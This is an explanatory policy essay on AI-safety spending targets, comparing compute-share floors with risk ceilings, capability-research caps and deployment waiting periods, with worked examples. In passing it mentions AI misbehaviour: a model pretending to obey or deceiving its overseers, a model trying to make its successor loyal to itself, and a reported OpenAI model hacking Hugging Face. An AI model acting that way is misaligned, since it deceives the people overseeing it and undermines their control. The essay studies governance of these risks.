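# Spending targets as commitments to AI safety

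## What a spending target for AI safety promises

A spending target for AI safety is a promise or rule under which a company or government puts a stated amount of money, staff or computing power into making artificial intelligence less likely to cause harm. The amount is usually a fixed share of some total. In 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, and a year later the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, treats both as forerunners of current proposals. Governments have set targets of the same form for research, defence and foreign aid for decades. A target should be judged by whether meeting it makes a company safer than it would otherwise have been.

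A wider argument about how fast AI should advance made the matter urgent in 2026. That summer, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace" AI, meaning to deliberately delay when it reaches a given level of capability. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. But Anthropic itself did not slow down. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's internal data and found that it was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

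*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project a week after the open letter, named two main uses for the computing power that a slowdown would free: serving customers for revenue and doing safety research. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, includes a similar choice in its definition of pacing. Once automated AI research passes a risk threshold, it wants companies to move resources either into spreading existing AI more widely or into making further automation safer. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes pacing as a popular idea in Washington and San Francisco that no one yet knows how to implement. In September six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and promised to monitor their models, but as Gan notes, the accord sets aside no computing power for safety research.

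### Where a lab's compute goes

Companies that train the most capable models, usually called labs, measure their computing power (compute) in chip-hours. Since chips differ in speed, a total is meaningful only after someone converts the hours on each type of chip into hours on one reference chip.

Gan sorts a lab's compute into three uses. Capability research trains stronger models and tests better methods. Safety research makes those models less likely to cause harm. External inference runs finished models for customers, for example to answer questions or write code. All three run on the same chips, so chip time given to safety research can't be used to earn money or advance the technology.

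Gan's calculations assume that capability research takes 50 percent of compute, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent. The real split varies between labs and changes quickly. Estimates Gan collects suggest that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. According to Anthropic's own accounts, paying customers used at most 38 percent of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, internal use and free users. These figures are shares of dollars spent, not of chip-hours, and the research portion includes some safety work.

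Labs use a smaller share of their chips to run safeguard classifiers, which are models that check customers' traffic for misuse. Another small share sits idle at any moment because the chips are spares, are broken or are in new racks that have not started up. Labs also do internal inference, which means running their own models for tests, for coding help and for the practice runs from which models learn. The same kind of internal inference job can serve either capability research or safety research.

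A lab therefore cannot simply look up its safety share. Anthropic told investors that it treats compute as "a single, fungible pool" and plans the total rather than each workload. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) nevertheless proposed the division of compute as a public metric. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute between July 13 and July 20. Gan points out that the estimate rests on best-effort labels for a single week.

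### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Suppose a lab wants to stop its AI agents from sabotaging the software they write. The chip-hours and salaries it devotes to research on detecting sabotage are inputs. A working monitor and two papers from that research would be outputs. The outcome is the change in how often sabotage succeeds or, at the largest scale, in the probability of a catastrophe.

A spending target commits a lab only to inputs. The lab might use every chip-hour it promised and still build a monitor that a capable agent can evade, while a researcher with a good idea and very few chips might build one that works.

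A target could instead be set for research outputs, which are visible from outside but depend heavily on what a lab chooses to publish and where. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort the titles of labs' publications into safety, capability and other work, and so estimate each lab's safety share over time. It warns against comparing Google DeepMind directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, because an entry in a paper index isn't equivalent to a post on a company's front page.

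Outcomes matter most, but they are much harder to observe than spending. Gan's model quantifies safety knowledge exactly by its effect on the hazard, which is the probability of a catastrophe in a given month if none has happened yet. Adding log 2 to the stock of knowledge halves the hazard in every later month. No instrument measures this knowledge in a real lab, and Gan assumes the model's hazard functions instead of estimating them. Compute can be counted, which the AI Futures Project gives as the appeal of compute shares, while conceding that they are an imperfect proxy for lower risk.

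### What a target has to specify

"Twenty percent for safety" leaves most of a target undefined. Its author still has to settle at least six points.

**The numerator** is the spending that counts as safety. Much research helps with both safety and capabilities, so the numerator depends heavily on how this mixed work is classified. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal from the AI Futures Project, classifies any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. A lab that counted all mixed work as safety research could report a far larger number for the same activity. The choice of unit also affects what the number measures. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's metrics, the company cautioned that a compute share does not directly measure a lab's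 whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models.

**The denominator** is the total of which the numerator is a share. It could be all compute, research compute or all spending. The research group Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including staff and share-based pay as well as chips. A fifth of that is roughly $1.9 billion, which a lab could spend largely on salaries without reassigning any chips to safety work.

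**The period** covers both the date of the total and the time over which the lab spends its share. Labs grow so fast that the date can change the size of the promise severalfold. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's compute grew about threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, a fifth of the chips a lab holds on signing day is less than 7 percent of the chips it holds a year later and about 2 percent after two years. OpenAI's pledge was of this kind, since it referred to the compute the company had secured to date. A share of the compute a lab holds at any given time grows with the lab.

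A spending target can be **a floor or a cap**. A floor is a minimum share for one use, such as safety research, and a cap is a maximum share for another, such as capability research. A lab can meet a safety floor by taking chips from customers, and in Gan's model every new capability then still arrives on its original date. It can meet a capability cap by giving all the freed chips to customers, and then safety research gets more time but no more chips. Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest a 15 percent cap in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the blog edition of the same proposal. The AI Futures Project's earlier plan combined two floors, 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety, which leave at most 5 percent for capability research and so also act as a cap.

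Someone has to check whether the lab has met its target, either the lab itself or an outsider who can inspect its records. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues for regular reports of how a lab divides its compute, confirmed by an outside auditor. The auditor would have to establish that the chips it knows about are doing what the lab claims and that the lab isn't using others it hasn't disclosed.

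A spending target is only a statement of intent unless missing it has a consequence. Dean and Larsen want labs to publish their figures through channels where misreporting carries a penalty, starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and moving to financial disclosures or regulation with real liability. But a lab that honestly reported 12 percent against a target of 20 percent would face no penalty unless a separate rule made the target binding.

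### How a target can go wrong

Even a fully specified spending target can fail in ways that a lab's accounts do not reveal. The crudest is relabelling, in which the lab meets the target by reclassifying existing spending without changing its work. For example, it might move the costs of a team that tests whether models follow instructions from its capability budget to its safety budget.

Additionality is the part of the counted spending that would not have happened without the target. If a lab already planned to raise its safety share from 4 percent to 12 percent, and then pledges and delivers 20 percent, the pledge accounts for only 8 of the 16 points of the rise. Even an auditor with perfect records of every chip could not observe additionality, because it depends on what the lab would have done without the pledge.

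Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. Here the target does change the lab's behaviour, but in the wrong direction. If chip-hours earn credit, even honest managers have a reason to favour safety projects that use many chips over projects that use fewer but might teach them more. Dean and Larsen make the same point about their own scheme. They worry most that labs will move work to compute outside the company or misclassify capability research.

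### One disclosure, several safety shares

Dean and Larsen illustrate a disclosure with an invented lab, and their example shows how much depends on definitions. Out of every 100 units of the lab's compute, 19 serve customers, 4 run safeguard classifiers, 64 go to capability research, 4 go to other research and 7 sit idle.

Those figures add up to 98. The other 2 units also serve customers, but the lab later trains its models on the resulting data, so Dean and Larsen add them to capability research, for a capability total of 66. They count the same way in a second example, in which a lab has slowed down. Its capability allocation is 20, made up of 19 units of capability research and about 1 unit of customer data.

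The 4 units of other research are the closest thing in the example to safety research. They are 4 percent of all compute and about 6 percent of the 68 units of research compute. The 6 percent share is close to the figure Anthropic reported for its week in July, and it barely changes if the 2 units of customer data are added to the research total. If the lab also counts its safeguard classifiers as safety, the safety total doubles to 8 units. There is a fair case for counting them because they prevent misuse, but they protect a product that is already on sale and add little to knowledge of how to make the next model safe.

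The table shows how a 20 percent target would apply to this lab under five definitions. The extra safety compute is assumed to replace capability research, so the totals stay fixed.

| Counted as safety | Divided by | Share now | Units needed for 20% | Extra units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other research | All compute (100) | 4% | 20 | 16 |
| Other research | Compute in use (93) | 4.3% | 18.6 | 14.6 |
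| Other research | Research compute (68) | 5.9% | 13.6 | 9.6 |
| Other research and classifiers | All compute (100) | 8% | 20 | 12 |
| Other research and classifiers | Research compute and classifiers (72) | 11.1% | 14.4 | 6.4 |

The lab has to devote 16 more units to safety under the strictest definition, but only 6.4 under the loosest. In the two rows that include classifiers, it could add all of those units by running more classifiers, without increasing safety research.

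The source of the extra compute also matters. If the lab in the third row takes it from customers instead of capability research, the research total grows along with the safety work, and reaching 20 percent takes 16 units of safety research instead of 13.6. The lab could also hit the target without adding any safety research. If it cut capability research from 64 units to 16 and gave the difference to customers, its unchanged 4 units of safety research would make up a fifth of the research total. That would slow capability research drastically, which might be good, but most people wouldn't expect it from a pledge to spend more on safety.

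Two labs could thus announce the same percentage and commit to very different things. Judging a target means asking whether the lab or government keeps its promise, whether the spending it counts is real, and whether that spending lowers risk.

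## The case for a fixed share

The best-known proposal for a fixed share is from October 2023, when *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on "major tech companies and public funders" to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on "ensuring safety and ethical use". The paper described this as comparable to what they spend on making AI more capable. Its 24 authors included several of the most cited researchers in the field, and *Science* published a revised version in 2024.

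They count a broad range of spending toward the share, including spending on ethical use. The technical problems they list are narrower: overseeing models that can produce false but convincing output, making models behave predictably in new situations, understanding their inner workings, testing them for dangerous abilities, and preparing for failures so far seen only in theory, such as a model that pretends to obey. They measure the share in money rather than compute, and they set no date and name no auditor.

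A group of Western and Chinese scientists, including Bengio, repeated the figure on October 31, 2023, after a meeting at Ditchley Park in England. Their statement, included in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), calls for AI developers to make a "minimum spending commitment of one third" of their research and development budgets to safety, and for governments to fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, later told CBS News that labs should devote "like a third" of their computing power to safety research. That is probably a heavier demand than a third of the budget, since safety research usually needs relatively little compute. CBS News asked the labs for their current shares, and none gave a number.

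The AI Futures Project's plan of August 2026 would have the US government require frontier companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. Companies could also donate the safety compute to outside nonprofits. The safety floor would start at about 5 percent, low enough that little would be lost if a company spent all of it on capabilities. Regulators would adjust the rules until the work produced safety progress without much capability progress before raising the floor to around 25 percent. The group wants strict limits in force by the time AI reaches what it calls Automated Coder, the point at which companies would rather fire all their human programmers than give up AI. Until then, it recommends a pilot with a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent.

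A third proposal ties the share to a test score. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asked labs to commit 25 percent of compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and more as scores rise further. The index, from Epoch AI, combines performance on many benchmarks, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. ptd calls the demand "obviously, not enough" but thinks that labs might accept it and that it would set a useful precedent.

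A trigger like this helps people who disagree about the danger agree on a promise. *AI companies commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends for this reason that labs make commitments conditional on warning signs. An executive who thinks a score of 205 is decades away gives up very little by signing.

Gan's illustrative lab, with 50 units of compute for capability research, 5 for safety and 45 for customers, shows how much the three proposals differ:

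- If the lab divided its research money in the same way as its chips, one third of research would come to about 18 units of safety work, leaving about 37 for capabilities.
- The AI Futures Project's two floors would raise safety to 25 units and cut capability research from 50 units to 5.
- ptd's proposal also requires 25 units of safety work, but the lab could take all 20 extra units from customers and leave capability research untouched.

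### Why labs would spend too little

The economic argument starts with who benefits from safety research. The Ditchley signatories called AI safety a "global public good". If a lab develops and publishes a way to detect deceptive models, every competitor can use it for free, while the lab pays the whole cost. The lab also bears only part of the harm when its models fail. Bengio and colleagues compare AI companies to manufacturers that save money by releasing waste into rivers.

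Suppose a safety project costs $100 million and would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, including $50 million to the lab itself. Society would gain a net $900 million, but the lab would lose $50 million, so a lab that considers only its own finances would reject the project. A required share gives the lab a budget for such projects.

The argument also holds only if ordinary AI progress will not produce the missing safety as a by-product. Bengio and colleagues argue that some of the problems are "unlikely to be solved by simply making AI systems more capable", partly because a more capable model is better at exploiting weaknesses in its developers' tests. They cite an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety, which they take as a sign of neglect. Publications are a poor guide to spending, and Anthropic's estimate of 6 percent of research compute is higher, but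 both figures are far below a third. Insurance Journal (2023) quoted Bengio as saying that the investment "needs to happen fast" because AI was advancing much faster than the precautions.

Labs have commercial reasons to fund some safety work, since customers want models that follow instructions and resist hijacking. A lab could fill much of its quota with that work and still reject the $100 million project. Bengio and colleagues also recommend legal liability for foreseeable harms, which would address the problem more directly by making the lab pay for more of the damage.

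### Chips are easier to count than risk

A regulator could instead order labs to keep the risk of catastrophe below some limit, but then someone has to estimate that risk. A lab and its auditor can settle a disagreement about whether safety research used 22 or 25 percent of compute by checking the records of which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. They have no such records to check if they disagree about whether the lab runs a 0.5 or a 2 percent risk of catastrophe each month. Even within the AI Futures Project, team members' median forecasts for Automated Coder range from 2027 to 2030.

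A clear rule matters most when someone has a reason to cheat. The AI Futures Project points out that a company could bribe officials under either a compute rule or a system of risk assessments, but that investigators would catch it more easily under a compute rule because violations are more "black-and-white". A risk assessor who had taken a bribe could always claim to have made an honest judgement. A uniform compute rule also gives a hostile government less room to single out a company it dislikes.

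But the records show only that the chips ran, and someone still has to decide whether the work was safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think no definition can identify exactly which work improves capabilities, because the boundary is too fuzzy. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring labs to publish the work they count as safety, so that rivals share any capability gains.

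The records also have to be complete. Lifland argues that nearly any limit on AI research requires audited disclosure first, because a lab could otherwise do the prohibited work on chips that nobody monitors. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would fail against a lab under strong pressure to cheat, and estimate that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, an auditor could distinguish a lab that devotes 25 percent to safety from one that devotes 10 percent, but could not reliably tell whether a lab had met a starting floor of 5 percent.

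### Spending without losing ground

Labs often say they would do more for safety if their competitors did the same. In BNN Bloomberg's *50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024), Hinton said that if one of the big companies pulled out of the race, the others would keep going. He doubted that companies would voluntarily set aside about a third of their computing resources for safety, but thought it might be possible if all of them had to.

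In Gan's model, with the values Gan uses, the pace of capability research rises with the square root of the compute it gets. If one of two identical labs moves a third of its capability compute into safety, its pace falls to the square root of two thirds, or roughly 82 percent, of its rival's. The gap then widens because the rival soon has better models, which it uses to speed up its own research. If both labs move a third, both slow to 82 percent of their earlier pace and neither gains on the other. The same holds for labs of different sizes if each moves the same fraction of its capability compute.

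Each lab still has to believe that the other is complying. Dean and Larsen expect audited disclosures to create that trust and perhaps start a "race to the top", in which labs compete to show restraint. *AI companies commitments* relies on publicity instead, on the theory that announcing a good action makes a lab more likely to carry it out and other labs more likely to copy it. Hinton's doubts apply to both proposals, because both depend on labs volunteering.

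A US rule would also leave Chinese labs free to spend everything on capabilities. The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead in raw capability is 4 to 8 months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, since Chinese labs learn a good deal from American models and algorithms. Requiring all American labs to spend the same share on safety could shrink their lead, but on these estimates they could lose some of it and still be ahead.

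### Deadlines and growth

Safety researchers at a lab compete for chips with teams launching products. Anthropic told investors that its demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity, as Gan notes, so someone usually has to wait. A study of how models deceive their overseers often lacks the deadline and expected revenue of a product launch, and a manager can postpone it by a month without anyone outside the team noticing. Hinton told BNN Bloomberg that soaring share prices were making the industry less attentive to safety.

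Supporters of a fixed share want a safety budget that managers may not spend on anything else. The benefit is largest for research that takes years to produce results, because a reserved budget can fund work that does not reduce near-term risk. The AI Futures Project admits that its preferred policy, a ceiling on each company's risk, might do too little to encourage long-term safety research because it rewards companies for keeping near-term risk low.

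The timing of safety spending also matters because, in Gan's model, safety knowledge lowers the hazard in every later month. A lab that spends its whole safety allowance in December therefore gets less from it than one that spends steadily through the year. A monthly target would protect safety work from deadlines better than an annual one.

Ring-fencing protects the size of the budget but doesn't ensure that it is spent well. If the share covers the whole company and no particular team controls it, managers can use it to monitor the product they are about to launch while the long-term researchers keep waiting. Ring-fencing can also keep a weak project going only because the lab needs its hours to meet the target.

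A commitment set as a percentage of current compute also grows with the lab, unlike OpenAI's pledge. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months for 18 months, so a constant 5 percent share provides eight times as much safety compute at the end as at the start.

But capability research also grows eightfold, so a constant share stops safety from falling further behind without helping it catch up, as ptd's rising share would. A lab may not be able to find enough good researchers and experiments to use eight times as much safety compute within 18 months. The AI Futures Project also calculates that most of the extra time gained from a constant split comes early on, when AI is less dangerous.

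### Where the percentages come from

None of these arguments produces a particular number. Bengio and colleagues base one third on parity with capability spending, but spending a third of a research budget on safety achieves parity only if another third goes to something else, such as turning models into products. If all research is either safety or capability research, as in Gan's model, a third for safety leaves two thirds for capabilities, and parity would require half. "Comparable" may be loose enough to cover a ratio of one to two, but then it could equally justify 25 or 40 percent.

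Parity is also hard to defend as a principle. It would make sense if a dollar of safety research cancelled the risk created by a dollar of capability research, but nobody knows whether it does. Applying the same one-third share to governments is even harder to justify. Governments exist partly to pay for public goods that companies neglect, so if companies underfund safety, public funders should devote a larger share to it than companies do.

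One third works better as a statement of priorities. It would make safety one of the main purposes of AI research, and Anthropic's share would be more than five times the 6 percent the company estimated in July. Anyone who accepts the underfunding argument can support raising the share without believing that 33 percent is the right level.

The AI Futures Project offers 25 percent as an example and doesn't derive it. The figure is what remains after 70 percent goes to customers and 5 percent to capability research. The lack of a derivation matters less because the group wants regulators to start with a low floor and adjust it as they learn.

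ptd does give a derivation. According to ptd, safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30 percent of the capital cost of a nuclear plant, and 25 percent is the midpoint. But the midpoint of a range of minimum estimates is probably too low even for nuclear plants. Capital costs also pay for equipment such as containment buildings and backup cooling, which protect against accidents that engineers already understand. The nearest equivalent at an AI lab is the monitors and safeguards on models already in use, whereas much of AI safety research is an attempt to find out what would work.

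A more basic flaw in the nuclear comparison is that regulators set requirements for how a plant must perform, and the safety share of its cost results from meeting them. An operator who spent 25 percent on safety and still had inadequate cooling would not get a licence. The nuclear precedent therefore supports safety standards more than it supports spending targets.

ptd bases the trigger of 205 points on a comparison between Chernobyl and the most damaging AI attack so far, which ptd takes to be the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. ptd puts the damage at $700 billion for Chernobyl and $3 billion to $6 billion for the hack. The strongest public model scored 169 at the time of the hack. ptd then assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points, because a 5-point rise used to go with a doubling of METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI can complete. Going from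 $4.5 billion, the midpoint of the range for the hack, to $700 billion takes about 7.3 doublings, or 36 points. Adding 36 to 169 gives 205.

Across the full range of damage estimates for the hack, the trigger moves only between 203 and 208. The doubling rate has a much larger effect. The trigger would fall to about 191 if danger doubled every 3 points, and rise to about 242 if it doubled every 10, well past the 210 at which AI outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work in the AI Futures Project's model. ptd admits that the doubling assumption is "heavily simplified and inaccurate", and an AI that can work on longer tasks does not necessarily do proportionally more damage.

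Even if the estimate is right, the trigger comes late. By ptd's reasoning, 205 is roughly the score at which an AI attack could do as much damage as Chernobyl. A lab that reached its 25 percent share only then would have the chips but still be waiting for most of the results.

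## The case for limiting risk or capability research instead

Paying for safety research is only one way to make AI development safer. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) also lists getting better at judging how risky a new capability is and being able to hold capabilities back when the risk is too high. Critics of spending targets prefer rules based on these two approaches. Some would limit the risk a lab may run and let the lab decide how much to spend to stay under the limit. Others would cap capability research and worry less about where the freed compute goes.

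Both groups think a lab can spend generously on safety and still be reckless. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued similarly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in prevention was not enough unless capabilities also advanced more slowly.

### A ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project plan that contains the 25 percent safety floor ranks it below a ceiling on risk. The plan would give several outside assessors the same access to each frontier company that its employees have. Each assessor would estimate the probability that the company's work over a coming period leads to an existential catastrophe. The government would average the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and a company over the limit would have to reduce its risk. The estimates have to cover future risk because nobody could correct the rules after an AI had irreversibly taken over.

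A related rule requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe, before each new step. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes and criticises a version in which a lab has to convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape human control. A lab that fails must halt development until it has dealt with the auditors' concerns. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes something close to this. According to *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the proposal would make companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would let the government block either.

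A risk ceiling is attractive because it rewards whatever lowers risk. Suppose a lab catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to the model instead of to people. Under a rule requiring it to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety, the lab could comply without doing anything about that model. Under a ceiling, the assessors' risk estimates would jump, and the lab would have to withdraw the model or find some other way to reduce the danger. It would also have a reason to pay for measures other than research, such as a more expensive model design whose reasoning people can read, or a named manager with the power to switch off a misbehaving model. The AI Futures Project imagines companies agreeing to use algorithms that are ten times less efficient but safer, since that would lower every company's assessed risk.

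Unlike a constant compute split, a ceiling could also slow labs most in the later stages of AI development, when delay is most useful. Each month is more dangerous then, and an extra month would produce more safety research because AIs would be capable enough to contribute to it. A lab with a strong safety case could go faster.

### Where 1 percent a month comes from

The AI Futures Project, for example, suggests a ceiling of roughly 1 percent a month on the risk of AI takeover from each company. It supposes that, at full speed, AI would take 1.5 years to get from Automated Coder to outperforming top human experts at nearly all intellectual work, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible takeover along the way. It guesses that a good assessment regime could cut that chance to around 40 percent without letting China overtake, and it assumes three frontier companies.

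The plan doesn't show its arithmetic, but this calculation fits its numbers. Three companies working for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries the same risk *h*, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *h*)^54, which equals 60 percent when *h* is about 0.94 percent. The same calculation for the full-speed scenario gives about 2.5 percent, so the ceiling would cut each company's monthly risk by around 60 percent.

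This is still an extraordinary amount of risk. The group compares it with US aviation regulators' limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion per flight-hour. A month has about 730 hours, so 1 percent a month is roughly 14,000 times that rate, and the event would be far worse. Yet the group thinks that keeping the risk down to 1 percent a month might be extremely hard.

The calculation also assumes that takeoff lasts only as long as it would at full speed. If a ceiling works partly by slowing labs down, the dangerous period lasts longer and risk accumulates over more months. Three companies that each carried a 1 percent risk per month would face a total risk of 42 percent over 18 months and about 60 percent over 30 months. Keeping the 30-month total at 40 percent would require a monthly ceiling below 0.6 percent per company. A regulator would therefore have to limit the total risk as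 well, or keep lowering the monthly ceiling as the period grew longer.

### The measurement problem

A ceiling on risk is useful only if assessors can tell a risk of 1 percent a month from one of 3 percent. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science is nowhere near ready for this. There are no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Labs publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model safe or just taught it to do well on the tests. Nobody knows how suddenly AI research might accelerate, so it is hard to put an upper bound on the risk even a few months ahead. Most of what labs claim about their own safety is too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute.

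Cotra thinks the industry will probably need shared safety standards, enforced internationally. The objection is that verification is coming before there is enough to verify. Labs and outside investigators first have to produce and publish much more evidence, so that other labs can copy what works and scientists with no stake in a lab's success can check whether the assessors are any good.

A lab's record won't quickly show how much risk it is running. A lab that ran a 1 percent risk of catastrophe every month would have an 89 percent chance of getting through a year without one. A lab that ran a 3 percent risk every month would still have a 69 percent chance, so a year without a catastrophe would do little to distinguish the two.

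Westover goes further and says that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Safety cases will therefore depend on judgement calls, made under heavy pressure to let the labs continue. Westover expects a kind of "safetywashing", in which labs win approval but carry on dangerously. Even a perfect detector of dangerous models wouldn't be enough. If a lab comes close to building one, someone less careful might steal its methods, and a lab that plans to stop at the last moment may find stopping harder than it expected.

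The AI Futures Project published this criticism about four months after its own plan, but the two are compatible. In that plan, the project called a risk ceiling its best guess at the ideal regime, but warned that the ceiling would need preparation and that a poor version could crowd out rules that are harder to game. Westover prefers blunter limits until the science matures. Labs might have to do their AI research with models at least six months old, or cap their spending on research compute at 10 percent of their compute spending at the end of 2026, or at zero.

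The difficulty of measuring risk is a good reason not to rely on a risk ceiling now. But it is a weak argument for spending targets, because a regulator who can't tell whether a lab is running a 1 or a 3 percent risk also can't tell whether devoting 25 percent of spending to safety is enough.

### A cap on capability research

Dean and Larsen's reallocation proposal of November 2026 avoids estimating risk. They want labs to publish audited figures for their compute and then move compute away from capability research. In their example, capability research falls from 66 percent of a lab's compute to 20 percent. Of the 46 percentage points freed, 32 go to customers, 7 to safeguard classifiers and 7 to other research, which includes safety. Other research rises from 4 percent of the lab's compute to 11 percent, which is more than a third of its remaining research compute, though no rule requires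 the lab to spend any of that share on safety.

Dean and Larsen suggest a 15 percent cap, which is stricter than their example. They roughly estimate that starting it in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (a period of very fast progress in which AIs do the AI research) by a year. They say this is "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover" and that governments should use the year to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement. Lifland explains this pessimism by arguing that researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, so getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that.

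A cap also leaves all the chips in place. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes this objection to the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the US and China, which would pause software progress while computing power kept growing. If the deal broke down, the accumulated chips would make the intelligence explosion much faster. A domestic cap carries a smaller version of the same danger. If the lab in the reallocation example abandoned the cap, it could immediately return all 46 points to capability research, more than tripling that research.

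The other common worry is that China would catch up. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) answers that the real US advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. At that ratio, if US labs put only 15 percent of their compute into capability research and Chinese labs put in 66 percent, the US labs would still use about twice as much compute for it. This is less reassuring if China pools its chips while US companies compete with one another, or if export controls fail. Parrack discusses both possibilities.

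### Conditional limits and the software overhang

Lifland calls a limit unconditional if it applies whatever happens, like a 10 percent cap on AI research compute throughout the period of rapid progress. A conditional limit depends on something else, such as a risk assessment or a capability threshold, so it might apply to one lab but not another, or to the same lab one week but not the next. A rule that requires safety cases is conditional, because a lab that makes its safety case may continue.

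The Institute for Progress (IFP) has proposed an if-then version of reallocation. Experts would identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Only labs that crossed a threshold would get incentives to move chips and staff out of that research. IFP does not argue that automated research justifies such incentives today. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to write guidelines in advance that include a suitable division of resources between capability research and safety work. A safety share could therefore take effect as part of an if-then rule.

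Waiting sacrifices little if the danger never arrives, but someone has to notice in time that a lab has crossed the threshold. IFP reported in August that Anthropic's tests put its latest models on a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup. A threshold based on the rate of progress would have caused an immediate dispute. Westover adds that a promise to stop later is hard to believe, whereas a company that slows down now has already given something up.

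Westover and IFP disagree mainly over whether the evidence already justifies accepting the downsides of such limits. Westover thinks it does, and points to incidents such as an OpenAI model's hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. IFP treats such incidents as a reason to prepare.

The effect of a limit also depends on which activity it restricts. If a rule only delays training runs, researchers can keep finding better ways to train models in the meantime. These unused improvements pile up into what Lifland calls a "software overhang". They could all reach the next model at once when the run goes ahead, and China or someone else could steal them before then. In Lifland's modelling, delaying a pretraining run (the long first stage of training) by six weeks while other research continues sets back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, although Lifland suspects this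 is a slight underestimate.

A waiting period does more, because it slows the research itself. The lab may train a new model but may not use it for AI research until some time has passed. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has agreed to try, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout. A wait of 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for legislation, would delay it by about two months. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a similar plan that lets training continue during the wait so that no overhang builds up.

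Waiting periods and caps could work together. In the post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as equal to or slightly better than waiting periods. Politics aside, they would combine the two, since a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has longer-term benefits.

### A floor without a cap, and a cap without a floor

A calculation shows how a safety floor and a capability cap work differently. It uses Gan's illustrative lab, with the lab's next major capability 12 months away and its total compute held constant. As in Gan's model, the pace of research rises with the square root of capability compute. The last column of the table is the lab's safety compute multiplied by the number of months before the new capability arrives.

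| Rule | Capability | Safety | Customers | Months to next capability | Safety compute used by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 5 | 45 | 12 | 60 |
| Safety floor of 25, chips taken from customers | 50 | 25 | 25 | 12 | 300 |
| Capability cap of 15, chips given to customers | 15 | 5 | 80 | 22 | 110 |
| Both, remaining chips given to customers | 15 | 25 | 60 | 22 | 550 |

The lab takes all 20 extra units from customers, so the floor doesn't delay the new capability. The lab might instead cut some capability research to protect its revenue, but only a floor above 50 units would force it to. The cap delays the new capability by ten months, but the lab adds nothing to its safety budget because using the chips to serve customers brings in revenue and using them for safety research usually doesn't.

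Even so, the extra months let the lab use almost twice as much safety compute before the new capability arrives, while the floor alone lets it use five times as much. The floor therefore does more if safety research lacks chips, but if the research needs time, because each experiment depends on the last or because governments are slow to respond, only the cap helps.

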